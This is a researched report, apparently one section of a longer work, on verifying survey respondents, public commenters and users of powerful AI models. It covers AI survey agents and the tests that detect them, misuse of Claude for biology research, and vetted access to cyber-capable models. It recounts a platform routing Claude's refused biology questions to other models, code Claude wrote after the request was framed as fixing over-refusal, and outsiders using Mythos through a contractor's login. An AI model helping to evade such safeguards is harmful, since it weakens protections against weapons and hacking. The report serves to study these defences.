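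The best estimate so far comes from Zhang, Walatka and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms*. They tried 12 tests on several AI agents and on 211 people surveyed in person. Five tests, none of them attention checks, flagged many agents but few people. One examines typing rhythm, and another hides an instruction in transparent text that software reads but people cannot see. Zhang and colleagues then used these five tests on respondents from seven online sources.

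| Source of respondents | Failed at least one of the five tests |
|---|---|
| People surveyed in person | 2.4% |
| Prolific | 6.0% |
| Verasight | 8.6% |
| CloudResearch Connect | 10.8% |
| Cint Theorem | 11.8% |
| Clickworker | 14.3% |
| Qualtrics panel | 19.6% |
| MTurk, through CloudResearch | 41.0% |

A person who looks up an answer and pastes it in can also fail, so the figures for online sources are not counts of AI agents. The samples were small, from 76 to 205 people each. But the differences between the best and worst sources are too large to be due to chance, so the choice of supplier matters a great deal.

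Zhang and colleagues think it unlikely that they missed many sophisticated agents. Their tests caught every agent that worked without human help, including those running an improved version of Westwood's instructions, except one whose designer had seen the tests beforehand. That agent passed the four tests it attempted, but it took 22.5 minutes per survey and cost $6.23 to run, while the survey paid $1.

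This is good evidence that cheats who want money would not bother, but weaker evidence about someone who wants to change a result and expects to pay for it. At $6.23 each, the 52 answers that would have reversed any of Westwood's seven polls would cost $324. The larger obstacles for this attacker are getting enough accounts and finding out which tests the pollster uses. An audit that only counted failures might also miss the attack, since 2.1 per cent of a sample is less than the share of real people who failed the tests.

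Human fraud remains a serious problem. In the Association for Psychological Science's *The Biggest Threat to Online Data Collection Is Humans, Not Bots*, the researcher Leib Litman says that many apparent bots turned out to be people abroad with poor English who take surveys for money. Honest participants also use AI for some answers. Westwood cites a 2024 study in which 34 per cent of a Prolific sample admitted doing so for open-ended questions.

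A corrupted British poll went uncorrected for nearly a year. In April 2025 the Bible Society published *The Quiet Revival*, which used polling by YouGov to claim that 12 per cent of people in England and Wales attended church at least monthly, up from 8 per cent in 2018. YouGov later found fraudulent responses in the data, according to Research Live's *YouGov church attendance report withdrawn due to fraudulent responses*. The society retracted the report on 26 March 2026. There is no public evidence that AI was involved.

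People doubted the revival partly because the British Social Attitudes survey, which selects people at random, had found nothing like it. According to the Pew Research Center, the survey found that 8 per cent of 18- to 34-year-olds were Christian churchgoers in 2018 and 6 per cent in 2024. The Bible Society could not have discovered the fraud by itself. It told The Tablet that it had no access to YouGov's fraud checks and had to rely on the company's repeated assurances.

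### Twenty thousand comments in Southern California

The South Coast Air Quality Management District regulates air quality for more than 17 million people in and around Los Angeles. In June 2025 its board considered rules that would have put fees on gas furnaces and water heaters to encourage a switch to electric ones. The board rejected the rules by seven votes to five after receiving more than 20,000 comments against them. A district spokesperson told Canary Media that this was an unusually high number.

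The Los Angeles Times later used public records requests to investigate the comments and traced more than 20,000 of them to CiviClick, a Washington company that calls itself "the first and best AI-powered grassroots advocacy platform". Government Technology reprinted the report. The district's staff corroborated the finding, and Matt Klink, a public affairs consultant, took credit for the campaign. Canary Media writes that the consultant who hired CiviClick had industry ties, and that environmental and health groups want officials to investigate.

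The staff's confirmation establishes where the comments came from, but not how much of the text AI wrote or whether the people named on the comments had agreed to send them. Some press accounts go further than this evidence supports. KFI AM 640's *Bill Handel* (2026), a local radio summary, has a headline about 20,000 AI-written emails that stopped a law, while Planning Magazine writes more cautiously that an AI platform "may have helped generate" them. No one has shown that the comments decided the vote either. Two board members would have had to change sides to reverse it, and they could have opposed the fees for other reasons.

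A mass of comments from an AI platform could have very different origins. Residents may have agreed with the campaign and let software write their emails. This is close to signing a form letter, which advocacy groups have offered for decades, and it helps people who find it hard to write to an official. Someone may instead have sent comments in the names of real residents without their knowledge, which is impersonation and wrongs the residents as well as the regulator. It is also possible that the named senders were invented.

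Impersonation and invented people are older than language models. New York's attorney general reported in 2021 that nearly 18 million of the 22 million comments in a 2017 federal consultation on internet regulation were fake. A campaign funded by broadband companies had sent millions in the names of real people without their consent, and one college student had sent millions more under invented names. Such campaigns often reused the same wording, which investigators could search for, but a language model can word every comment differently at almost no cost.

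A regulator needs to know whether a real person meant to send a comment, so software that detects AI-written text is of little use. It would flag both a pensioner who asked a chatbot to tidy up her complaint and someone who used one to write complaints from a thousand invented pensioners.

### When officials stop believing real comments

Suppose an official receives 1,000 comments and learns that 400 are fake, but not which ones. The official could reasonably give every comment less weight, which would reduce the influence of the 600 people who wrote honestly. The official may also discount opposing comments more heavily, because it is easier to believe that opponents are fake than that supporters are.

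This creates another way to manipulate a consultation. Someone who wants a regulator to ignore a group of residents could send clumsy fake comments supporting the residents and then expose the fakes. A politician with poor poll numbers can likewise blame bots, and voters who have read about Westwood's experiment may find this plausible. Better detection would help only partly, because a test that wrongly flagged 2.4 per cent of people, as Zhang and colleagues' tests did, would cast doubt on 480 of every 20,000 genuine comments.

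People who think nobody will believe them also have less reason to write. Groups with no other way to reach an official probably lose the most, since a trade association can still ask for a meeting. So far this is more a prediction than a documented effect. The American Planning Association's Planning Magazine warns that AI is diluting communities' voices, but the warning is about fake comments drowning out real ones, not officials ignoring real ones. Some of the 20,000 opponents in Southern California may well have been sincere, and the publicity about CiviClick has made that harder for them to prove.

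### What the remedies cost

Checking respondents' identities excludes many honest people. Pew Research Center's *No Easy Fix for Bogus Respondents in Online Opt-In Polls* (2026) compared three kinds of screening on 11,114 people who had signed up for online surveys. Trap questions about unlikely behaviour removed 18 per cent of them, a commercial fraud-detection system removed 48 per cent, and matching respondents to a file of registered voters removed 64 per cent. Many honest adults aren't registered to vote, and a match shows only that the details belong to a real voter, not that this voter gave the answers. Matching also worsened "yea-saying", the habit of answering yes to everything, which is common among people who rush through surveys for money. Trap questions almost eliminated it, but the data date from November 2024, so this result does not apply to an agent like Westwood's, which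 was never caught by such questions.

Stricter checks, such as the document scans that some adult websites use to verify age, would keep out more fake respondents. Westwood warns that they raise serious privacy concerns, especially in surveys on sensitive topics, and don't guarantee that the person who passed the check is the one who completes the survey. Someone who has to show a passport before answering questions about drug use or an abortion may lie or leave. If only certain kinds of people leave, the check biases the sample.

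Random sampling protects polls better and requires no documents from respondents. Pew Research Center picks home addresses at random and invites people by post, so a cheat cannot sign up uninvited. In Pew's *Q&A*, Courtney Kennedy, its vice president of methods and innovation, says that someone with five bot accounts on open panels, each taking 200 surveys a day at $1 a survey, could in theory earn $30,000 a month. A member of Pew's panel who used AI to answer would earn about $22, she says. But recruiting people by letter is expensive because it takes time and labour, and a small charity or local newspaper may be able to afford only an open online poll.

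A regulator cannot solve its problem this way, because a consultation has to be open to everyone the rule affects. It could commission a random-sample poll alongside the consultation, and use the poll to learn how many people object and the comments to learn why. The number of comments would then matter much less, so submitting fake ones would have much less effect.

Proof of personhood, a more ambitious idea, lets users show that they are real and distinct people without revealing who they are. An issuer, such as a government office, checks a person once and lets their phone hold a secret digital credential. When the person comments on a proposed rule, the phone computes a tag from the secret and the name of the consultation, and attaches a mathematical proof that the tag came from a valid credential. The regulator cannot work out the person's name from the tag. But if the same person comments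 twice, the tags match, and the regulator can reject the duplicate. A person's tag is different in every consultation, so officials cannot use it to follow them from one to the next.

The credential shows that a comment comes from a real person, but not that the person wrote it. That is the right test for a consultation that allows AI help, but it is not enough for a poll meant to collect people's own answers. Holders can also rent out their credentials, and Litman found people trading MTurk worker accounts on Facebook. Renting 20,000 credentials unnoticed would be difficult, but finding 21 people to help distort an open online poll would not be.

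The harm to privacy and participation depends mostly on who issues the credentials. To stop people from collecting several, the issuer has to keep a record of whom it has already checked, which some schemes do by scanning irises. People without papers or a smartphone could be excluded, and a government could refuse credentials to its critics. People in Mali, for example, would have good reason to distrust their government's promise of anonymity.

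A cheaper option for regulators is to contact a random selection of commenters and ask whether they sent the comment. If 5 per cent of comments used a real person's name without consent, the chance of finding at least one among 50 people who reply is

$$1-0.95^{50}\approx 92\%.$$

This requires no identity check and does not deter people from commenting. It works best against impersonation, provided that the regulator finds the contact details independently, because whoever sent a fake comment can also supply an email address and answer the regulator's question. A lack of reply does not show that a commenter was invented, since many real people will not reply either.

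Outsiders can do some of this checking when comments are public records. *Was an AI-generated public comment filed in your name?*, a search site for the Southern California consultation, lets residents look for comments filed under their names. It attributes most of the comments in its database to bulk submissions by political firms, chiefly CiviClick and Swing Strategies of Sacramento. Public records also let an employer or a hostile neighbour look up what somebody told the regulator.

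## Biological research requests from qualified scientists

An identity check can show that a user is a scientist at a real institution, but not what the research is for. This matters in biology because someone developing a vaccine and someone developing a weapon may ask the same questions about the same pathogen. In September 2026 Anthropic described five cases in which the people using Claude for biology were apparently working scientists. It withheld their names, institutions and countries.

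| User | Reason for concern | What the safeguards did |
|---|---|---|
| Customers of a platform that resold AI access to dozens of life scientists | A grant application for work that could make a pathogen more harmful, at a military research institute | Blocked the application, but Claude later helped edit related research documents |
| A researcher with a credible institution behind the work | An early plan for research on a pathogen with pandemic potential | Confined the work to Anthropic's weakest models |
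| One customer of a reseller that served more than a dozen | A grant application whose findings could help to weaken a pathogen or to strengthen one | Did not block it, and Claude drafted the whole application in about an hour |
| A researcher in a state-supported programme | A design tool that could produce medicines or poisons | Let most of the work through |
| A researcher in a national programme | Redesign of harmful substances, which the researcher wanted progress reports to describe vaguely | Let most of the work through |

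Anthropic banned the accounts in all five cases. After the first case, it also worked with partners to take down the networks that had hidden the users' location, and informed other AI companies and governments. The platform's operator was back within days. The developer then changed the platform so that biology questions Claude would refuse went to other companies' models instead. Claude wrote much of the code for this because the developer presented it as a fix for excessive refusals.

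In the last three cases, Claude did most of what the users wanted before Anthropic closed their accounts. Several news organisations reported that Anthropic had "blocked" the research, which describes the original request in the first case but not these three.

Anthropic says it banned the last two researchers for using Claude from a region it does not serve. A user's location is much easier to establish than their intent, but it is a poor guide to that intent. The FBI concluded that the anthrax posted to American politicians and journalists in 2001 was sent by a scientist at the US Army's own biodefence laboratory, who died before he could be tried. He would have passed almost any check of identity, employer or country.

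### What Anthropic claims about intent and help

Anthropic does not claim that the scientists intended harm. Anthropic's Jacob Klein told Volz, "What we don't know is if the research was meant to be weaponised" (*Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons*).

Andrew Weber, a former Pentagon official who reviewed the findings before publication, told Volz that they were "chilling examples of state-sponsored biological weapons developers" using AI, which assumes what Klein said was unknown. Anthropic also looked through 30 days of activity associated with institutions of adversarial states and found about 35 research efforts. McPhillips presented all of them as potentially concerning in *Anthropic says it blocked possible attempts to use AI to develop bioweapons*, but Anthropic says most were ordinary civilian science.

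Scientists may not know what their work is for. Anthropic gives the example of Biopreparat, the Soviet biological weapons programme, which employed thousands of researchers. Most of them thought they were doing basic or defensive research. An AI provider that asked them about the purpose of their work would have received honest but misleading answers.

Anthropic is also careful about how much Claude helped. It says tests clearly showed that its 2025 models, such as Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4.5, were "well below the threshold" for meaningfully helping a sophisticated user with dangerous research. It can no longer give that assurance about its current models, though it does not say they have crossed the threshold. In the second case, it judged that the weak models had given mostly clerical help. The customer in the third case used Opus 5, a much stronger model, but anyone qualified to run that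 project could probably have written the application without AI, only more slowly.

### A trial with 153 novices

The best experimental evidence on uplift in the laboratory concerns beginners. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports an eight-week trial with 153 people who had little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. They worked without human guidance on five tasks that together imitate the process of making a virus from a known genetic sequence. The researchers randomly assigned 77 of them to use the internet and the leading AI models of mid-2025, with the safety filters switched off. The other 76 had only the internet.

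Four people with AI completed the core sequence of three tasks (5.2 per cent), compared with five people without it (6.6 per cent). This difference is far too small to show that AI made people worse at the tasks, since two more completions in the AI group would have reversed it.

The result also doesn't show that AI made no difference, because far fewer people succeeded than the researchers had expected. They had designed the trial assuming that about 19 per cent would succeed without AI and 40 per cent with it. They later calculated that, with so few successes, the trial had about a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success and a 73 per cent chance of detecting a tripling.

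Hong and colleagues then pooled the results of all five tasks to use information from people who completed only some of them. They estimated that AI makes success on a typical task of this kind about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.74, a reduction of about a quarter, to 2.62. This is useful evidence against claims that mid-2025 models made novices ten times as capable, but it does not exclude an effect of 2.5, which would be large. The researchers also chose this analysis after they had seen how few people finished the whole sequence. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, written by the team that ran the trial, claims only "some confidence" that there was not a large effect.

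The trial is weak evidence about the scientists in Anthropic's cases, because a trained biologist can spot a wrong answer that a beginner would follow, and knows what to ask next. The trial also left out acquiring materials and setting up a laboratory, steps that would stop many beginners but not someone who already works in a laboratory.

It may also have little bearing on newer models. SecureBio and RAND later analysed the participants' conversations with the AI and found that it often gave incorrect advice, according to Homeland Security Newswire's *A Startup Wants to Fight AI Bioweapons with AI*. Bad advice, as well as a lack of practical skill, therefore held the novices back. A better model can make fewer mistakes, even though it can't give a beginner manual skill.

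Developers describe their 2026 models in more worrying terms. Anthropic's June 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which describes the models' abilities and risks, states that Mythos 5 without safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors", but concludes that the model did not cross the company's threshold for help with novel chemical or biological weapons. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) says that Fable 5 outperforms experts on some highly complex biological tasks and could give malicious users abilities they could not find elsewhere.

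These statements are compatible with the trial because they concern stronger models and more capable users. But they come from the developer's own assessments, and no comparable laboratory trial with 2026 models seems to have been published. *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, a critique of Anthropic's assessment of a later model, argues that the company should consult more experts. It also objects that Anthropic had developed no new automated tests for the higher threshold since at least late May 2026.

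The distinction between helping beginners and helping experts may also be becoming less clear. Righetti, Lukosiute and Black explain in *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* that biosecurity researchers used to expect chatbots to help novices, and specialised biological models to help experts do more. AI coding agents could now help people modify or build those models.

### Checks on DNA orders

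An AI provider can control advice, but a biological project also needs materials. Many laboratories order custom DNA from companies that make it. According to ChinaTalk's *How the US and China Can Cooperate on AI Biorisk*, a careful company screens an order by comparing the requested sequence with databases of dangerous pathogens and toxins and checking whether the customer is suspicious. It then fills, delays or rejects the order.

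For years American companies screened nucleic acid synthesis orders voluntarily. A 2024 US framework required recipients of federal life-science funding to buy from companies that screen orders, but in May 2025 an executive order required agencies to revise or replace it, according to ASPR's *2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*. The White House issued the replacement on 5 November 2026, and it takes full effect in October 2027.

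NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* describes new rules that require anyone with federal life-science funding to buy synthetic DNA, and the benchtop machines that make it, from certified suppliers. The suppliers must verify their customers, screen orders above a minimum length, report those that raise concern and keep records for at least eight years. The National Institute of Standards and Technology will test the screening systems; previously, the government relied on suppliers' assurances. Researchers who break the rules can lose their funding and be barred from receiving more for up to five years, and one researcher's violation can count against the whole institution.

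Privately funded laboratories, companies and individuals are exempt, but two bipartisan bills in Congress, S. 3741 and H.R. 10197, could extend screening to them. NTI wants Congress to combine the two. The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI called for mandatory screening in a June open letter, as did leaders of DNA companies, according to FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026). DNA suppliers would bear most of the burden, so the AI companies risk less by supporting screening than the suppliers who signed do.

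Scientists found other gaps, as 王 reported in *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (2026), a Chinese summary of coverage in *Science*. Kevin Esvelt of MIT worries that people could structure orders to avoid screening. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins points out that the policy does not cover the many benchtop machines already in use, and that people can alter an organism without ordering new DNA. Drew Endy of Stanford calls the move from voluntary to verified screening real progress, but doubts that NIST will have the money to do its part.

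The policy also applies only in the United States, and ChinaTalk estimates that China has about 34 per cent of the world's DNA suppliers. In *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, Hopkins (2026) suggests that foreign suppliers may adopt American standards to keep selling to American customers, and notes parallel efforts in the UK, the EU and New Zealand. However, a buyer can still avoid careful screening by finding a single supplier with lax standards.

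Screening would probably have done little in Anthropic's five cases. The policy did not apply to the researchers, and the one in the second case probably already had samples of the pathogen. A real scientist would also pass a supplier's customer check. Screening is more useful against beginners like those Hong and colleagues studied, who have no institution to supply materials. It also leaves a record that investigators can examine years later.

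### Who watches the laboratory

A laboratory's own institution can more easily find out what happens in the lab than an AI company or a DNA supplier can. Its biosafety staff can inspect the work, compare it with the approved plan and stop it. US law also requires laboratories that hold certain dangerous pathogens and toxins to register with the government, which vets the people who have access to those materials.

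Oversight still has gaps. Homeland Security Newswire's *Enhancing Border Biosecurity in the Age of AI-Enabled Biology* notes that American authorities have found unlicensed laboratories only by accident, and that some legitimate researchers deliberately ignore rules on transporting samples because following them takes too long. The new DNA policy will also give biosafety officers more work, and Esvelt expects the burden to be heavy.

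Making institutions responsible for their scientists gives them a reason to supervise, but also a reason to hide violations if one researcher's offence could end everyone's funding. This arrangement fails altogether when the institution is running a weapons programme, where a scientist may answer to a director and a ministry that both want the work done. The Biological Weapons Convention prohibits such programmes, but it has no inspectors to visit suspect laboratories.

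### Which signals are informative

Anthropic was suspicious of the first case partly because of the military institute. That is a good reason to ask more questions, but armies also develop vaccines. The disguised accounts are weaker evidence than they seem, because Anthropic doesn't serve these regions and anyone there who wants to use Claude, even to study cancer, has to hide their location.

The researcher in the fifth case asked for vague progress reports, which is more revealing because it kept details out of documents about the programme itself. But scientists sometimes do this to protect a patent or because a funder requires secrecy.

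If weapons work is rare, even a good warning sign will mostly pick out innocent people. Suppose that one in 1,000 scientists who ask about a sensitive subject is working on a weapon. A warning sign appears for 80 per cent of the weapons scientists and 5 per cent of the others. The chance that a scientist with the warning sign is working on a weapon is

$$\frac{0.001\times0.8}{0.001\times0.8+0.999\times0.05}\approx1.6\%.$$

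The numbers are invented, but they show why a provider should treat such a sign as a reason to investigate, not as proof.

Signals that are hard for the user to fake would be more useful. A provider could find the contact details of a biosafety committee itself and ask whether the committee had approved the scientist's project. It could then check over several months whether the scientist's requests stayed within that project. A sudden interest in making a pathogen more harmful would be more concerning if the approved work did not require it. But these checks only work if the committee is independent of whoever wants the dangerous research.

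Anthropic concludes that it can safely offer its strongest biological capabilities only to trusted users, and only if it checks their accounts and institutions and retains some of their data. The platform in the first case used a service that kept no record of its users' conversations. A drug company may want the same arrangement to protect a discovery worth billions, so keeping records that would expose misuse also burdens honest research.

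### What wrongful refusals cost

Anthropic launched Fable 5 with almost all biology questions blocked, although it knew that most people asking them would be legitimate. When the filter detected such a question, a less capable model answered instead. pharmaphorum's *Anthropic puts life sciences at heart of new AI model* reports a swift backlash from AI researchers. In August 2026, Anthropic said that a new filter had reduced switches to the less capable model by about 85 per cent in its tests. Patients can now more easily ask about their laboratory results, but the filter still sends professional work in virology, toxicology and molecular design to the less capable model.

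The 85 per cent figure does not measure how many legitimate requests the filter still diverts, and no one knows how many treatments will be delayed as a result. How much researchers lose depends on how much better Fable 5 is than the model that answers instead, so the loss should be greatest for the difficult research where Anthropic also considers Fable 5 most dangerous.

*Anthropic, please don't ruin bio for everyone*, an opinion essay, argues that imagined catastrophes don't justify restrictions without empirical evidence, and that Chinese models would catch up in less than a year. Its demand for evidence is fair, and the trial gives some support to the view that AI's help to novices has been exaggerated. But a trial of beginners with 2025 models can't show that it is safe to give experts much stronger ones, and waiting for evidence from a real attack would be reckless. The first case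 partly supports the point about other models, because the platform sent refused questions elsewhere. A delay of several months could still be valuable if governments used it to implement DNA screening.

Trusted access is meant to reduce how much restrictions hinder research, as it does for cybersecurity professionals. According to Anthropic's *Expanding support for scientists*, the company is working with the US government on a programme that gives life scientists access to its Mythos-class models, and has enrolled the first participants. Under a separate plan for academic and nonprofit laboratories, the company verifies the principal investigator, who can then add the rest of the laboratory. This is convenient, but the company depends on one person's judgement about everyone else. If biology programmes adopt similar rules, they will also favour established scientists over people at small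 companies or without a permanent post.

In WDBO's *Anthropic says it blocked misuse of its AI that could have supported biological weapons*, John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell University, objects that AI companies are making "value judgments at societal scale" without democratic oversight. Scientists who are wrongly refused or banned seem to have no independent body to complain to. Anthropic had good reason not to name the researchers in its five cases, since it could not show that they had done anything wrong. But because they are anonymous, nobody outside the company can ask them for their account.

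## Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's vetted access for cyber work

In 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI both stopped offering their models' strongest hacking abilities to every paying customer. Anthropic offered Claude Mythos Preview, its most capable model at the time, only to organisations it had chosen. OpenAI let individual security workers apply for access and checked their identities. Both companies wanted people who repair software to get the new abilities before people who attack it, so they needed a way to tell the two groups apart.

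### Anthropic's choice of partners

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026, together with Project Glasswing, the programme for sharing it. Engadget's *Anthropic expands its Claude Mythos preview to more partners* quotes the company as saying it withheld the model from the public because AI could now find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled people. Mythos Preview had already found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. Anthropic expected such abilities to spread soon, possibly to people with no commitment to safety, and wanted to give defenders a head start.

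Anthropic decided who could take part. Its named launch partners were Amazon Web Services, Apple, Broadcom, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Google, JPMorganChase, the Linux Foundation, Microsoft, Nvidia and Palo Alto Networks. Other organisations brought the total to roughly 50. Anthropic also promised up to $100 million in credits for using the model, according to Quartz (2026).

The best argument for choosing a few large members is that many other people depend on their software. If Apple or Microsoft fixes a flaw in its own software, it protects customers who have never heard of Mythos. A freelance tester who finds the same flaw still has to persuade the company to fix it.

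By June the partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026). That is about 200 per member. To fix a flaw, the software's maker has to write an update and users have to install it. Attackers can study the update to learn what was wrong, as the operator of exploit_agent did, so the discoveries help most when updates reach users' machines quickly.

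In June Anthropic extended the programme to about 150 more organisations, after working for several weeks with its partners, open-source maintainers and the US government. It has restricted later Mythos models in the same way. According to the release history in Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, Mythos 5 went to a small group of vetted partners, who temporarily lost access because of US export controls, and Mythos 5.1 was also limited to a small set of organisations.

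### How dangerous the model was

The best independent evidence comes from *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* by the AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body. AISI called Mythos Preview a step up from earlier models.

In one test, AISI gave Mythos Preview capture-the-flag exercises, in which the solver breaks into a practice system to retrieve a hidden piece of text. The model succeeded in 73 per cent of the expert-level exercises. AISI also had it attack a simulated company network in a 32-step exercise called The Last Ones. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish, and it took over the whole network in three of ten attempts, according to The Decoder's *Claude Mythos can autonomously compromise weakly defended enterprise networks end-to-end*. But the network had no security staff or monitoring, so the test could not show whether the model would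 succeed against a well-defended company.

A newer version of Mythos Preview finished The Last Ones in six of ten attempts in May. It also finished a second simulation, Cooling Tower, in three of ten (Shah, 2026, *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*). Ten attempts are too few to measure an improvement precisely. A model with a true success rate of 45 per cent could easily score three in one set of ten and six in the next. The Cooling Tower result is somewhat better evidence of progress because no model had finished that simulation before.

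In November 2025, AISI estimated that models' hacking abilities were doubling every eight months, and by February 2026 it had shortened that estimate to 4.7 months. The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack* reports that Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then substantially exceeded even the faster trend, though it is unclear whether this was a lasting change or a single jump.

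Some people suspected that Anthropic had exaggerated. UC Today's *Is Claude Mythos All It’s Hyped Up to Be?* found AISI's early results more nuanced than the publicity, and a company gains attention by announcing that its product is too dangerous to sell. It is reasonable to doubt the model's ability to attack well-defended networks, because AISI did not test this. Claims about finding flaws are harder to doubt because the software's makers can check them. A later OpenAI model found 81 previously unknown flaws in the Firefox browser that Mozilla, its maker, rated as high severity. Firefox's engineers had already searched the code with several generations of AI models, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Cyber found 81 Firefox flaws earlier AI testing missed* (2026).

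A better objection is that Anthropic didn't need to withhold the whole model. In late April OpenAI released GPT-5.5, which completed The Last Ones in two of ten attempts, close to Mythos Preview's initial three. GPT-5.6 Sol, released in July, completed it in seven of ten, according to OpenAI. Ordinary customers could use both models for other work while filters and refusals blocked dangerous requests. This restricted honest users less than Anthropic's approach did, but it relied on safeguards that people keep finding ways around. Anthropic's partners had only a few weeks before a model with a similar score on this one test went on general sale. Whether that head start was worth it depends mostly on how many flaws they repaired in that time, which Anthropic's count of flaws found doesn't measure.

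### Outsiders on the first day

A small group on a private Discord channel used Mythos Preview from the day Anthropic announced it, according to a Bloomberg report summarised in The Decoder's *Unauthorized users breach Anthropic's restricted Mythos AI model*. They got in using the credentials of a member who worked as a contractor for Anthropic, with the help of information leaked from another company. Bloomberg's source said the group could also use other unreleased Anthropic models.

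The group reportedly used the model for nothing more harmful than building simple websites to try it out. Anthropic said it was investigating and had no indication that the access extended beyond the contractor's environment or that anyone had compromised its own systems.

That statement is reassuring about Anthropic's network, but Glasswing was meant to keep the model itself away from people Anthropic had not approved. The use was harmless by luck, since a group that wanted to break into hospitals could have used the same login.

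Even if a model is restricted to 50 organisations, many people could let an outsider in, including those organisations' employees and suppliers and Anthropic's own contractors. An outsider could gain access if just one of them lost a password or lent it to a friend.

Giving more defenders access also creates more ways for outsiders to get in. Suppose each organisation has a 1 per cent chance of letting an outsider in during a year, independently of the others. With 50 organisations, the chance that at least one lets an outsider in is about 40 per cent. With 200, roughly the number after the June expansion, it is about 87 per cent. The 1 per cent is invented, and a bank with thousands of users probably carries more risk than a small software project.

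### From checking companies to checking people

The GTG-1002 hackers got help from Claude partly by claiming to work for security firms. A model cannot verify such a claim from the conversation alone. OpenAI addressed this problem by asking people for evidence before giving them more permissive models.

OpenAI began by vetting organisations, announcing in April 2025 that they would have to verify their identity before using its latest models. Forrester's *OpenAI Requires Identity Verification For Access To Its Latest Models* predicted that developers would have to show a photo ID from a permitted country and prove that they belonged to their organisation, and that each developer could act for only one. This would make it harder for a banned developer to come back through another company. But the analyst Avivah Litan told IT Brew (2025) that the process verified organisations rather than individual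 users, so OpenAI might know which organisation held an account but not who was using it.

OpenAI added checks on individuals in February 2026, in a pilot called Trusted Access for Cyber. *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (OpenAI, 2026) gives the example of the request "find vulnerabilities in my code", which could come from a programmer or from a thief who had copied the code. OpenAI therefore wanted to know more about the person asking.

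On 14 April, a week after Anthropic announced Glasswing, OpenAI said it was expanding its vetted access scheme to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams. It also introduced GPT-5.4-Cyber, a model that refused fewer security requests. OpenAI wrote in *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) that it was neither practical nor appropriate to "centrally decide who gets to defend themselves". The company preferred objective criteria, such as identity checks, which it could gradually automate. The programmer Simon Willison took the announcement as a reply to Mythos and, in a piece also titled *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026), called it "difficult to follow".

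### How an individual gets in

In August OpenAI renamed the scheme Daybreak and split it into two tiers, Blue and Red. According to OpenAI's help pages, in November 2026 individuals had to complete the steps below.

Applicants need a paid plan and a secure account before OpenAI will start the identity check. To secure the account, they must turn on Advanced Account Security, a stricter set of login rules, and register a hardware key, a small device that plugs into a computer or taps against a phone.

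Applicants next show a government identity document, and Persona, a company that checks identities for other businesses, processes a photo of it. OpenAI also runs know-your-customer checks and looks at signals of trust such as the health of the applicant's device, according to Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access*.

OpenAI then decides whether to approve the applicant based on their identity, the risk, the intended use and how much they could contribute to security in general. Approved members must turn on the extra permissions when they need them. They may test only systems they own or have permission to test, and may not share or resell their access.

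The hardware key protects the account after OpenAI admits the user. Anyone who learns a password can use it, but a hardware passkey relies on a secret that never leaves the device. At each login the website sends a new challenge, the key signs it with the secret, and the website checks the signature. A fake login page cannot obtain the secret or reuse the signature later. OpenAI does not accept a passkey stored on a phone or in a password manager for this purpose, because it wants one that nobody can copy.

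OpenAI announced that individual members would have to meet the hardware requirement from 1 September 2026, but its help pages later gave existing members until 1 October. Organisations go through a separate process. In May, they could confirm that their own login systems resisted phishing instead of meeting the hardware requirement.

A hardware key stops someone who has stolen a password, but it doesn't stop the account's owner from letting others in. The Discord group included the contractor whose login it used, and someone who is willing to share a password can also use their key to log a friend in.

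### What each tier allows

| Access in late November 2026 | Who can get it | What changes |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | Ordinary users | Normal safeguards; no specialised cyber models |
| Daybreak Blue | Approved individuals and organisations | Fewer refusals from GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna and some older models |
| Daybreak Red | Approved organisations, with a few individual exceptions | Fewer refusals from GPT-6 Astra; access to GPT-5.6 Cyber |
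| Red with further approval | Selected organisations | Access to GPT-6 Cyber |

In *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026), OpenAI reports testing its models on requests for advanced attack work, such as getting past a login or combining several flaws into one attack. GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5 per cent of these requests with standard access and 2 per cent with Blue access. GPT-5.6 Cyber, which is available only with Red access, completed 95 per cent.

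A light check may not be enough for Blue, despite these figures. OpenAI's test measures whether a model will build an attack, but a skilled attacker may need help only with finding a flaw. Fernholz reports in *OpenAI released a new cybersecurity model. Is that enough?* that Max Justicz, an engineer who looks for security flaws as a hobby, needed about two hours with Blue to find one that could have let hackers take control of servers running the Ubuntu operating system. Justicz told TechCrunch that he got access by uploading a photo of his driving licence. He reported the flaw, and the software's maintainers fixed it.

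### Access to GPT-6 Astra

On 1 September OpenAI announced that GPT-6 Astra was its first model to reach the "Critical" level for cybersecurity under the company's risk framework. OpenAI uses this rating to mean that Astra, with the right tools, can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that, in expert-led tests, the model broke out of a hardened web browser's protections and ran commands on the underlying computer.

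OpenAI planned to sell Astra for ordinary work and at first limit its most advanced hacking abilities to a small group of testers. Fortune (2026) reported that the group included the US government and companies responsible for critical infrastructure, but that OpenAI declined to name the organisations. Blue members were supposed to get access next. By late November they still had standard safeguards on Astra, unless they worked inside an organisation with Red approval. OpenAI said it was working to change this, but a newer model, GPT-6.2 Astra, also required Red approval.

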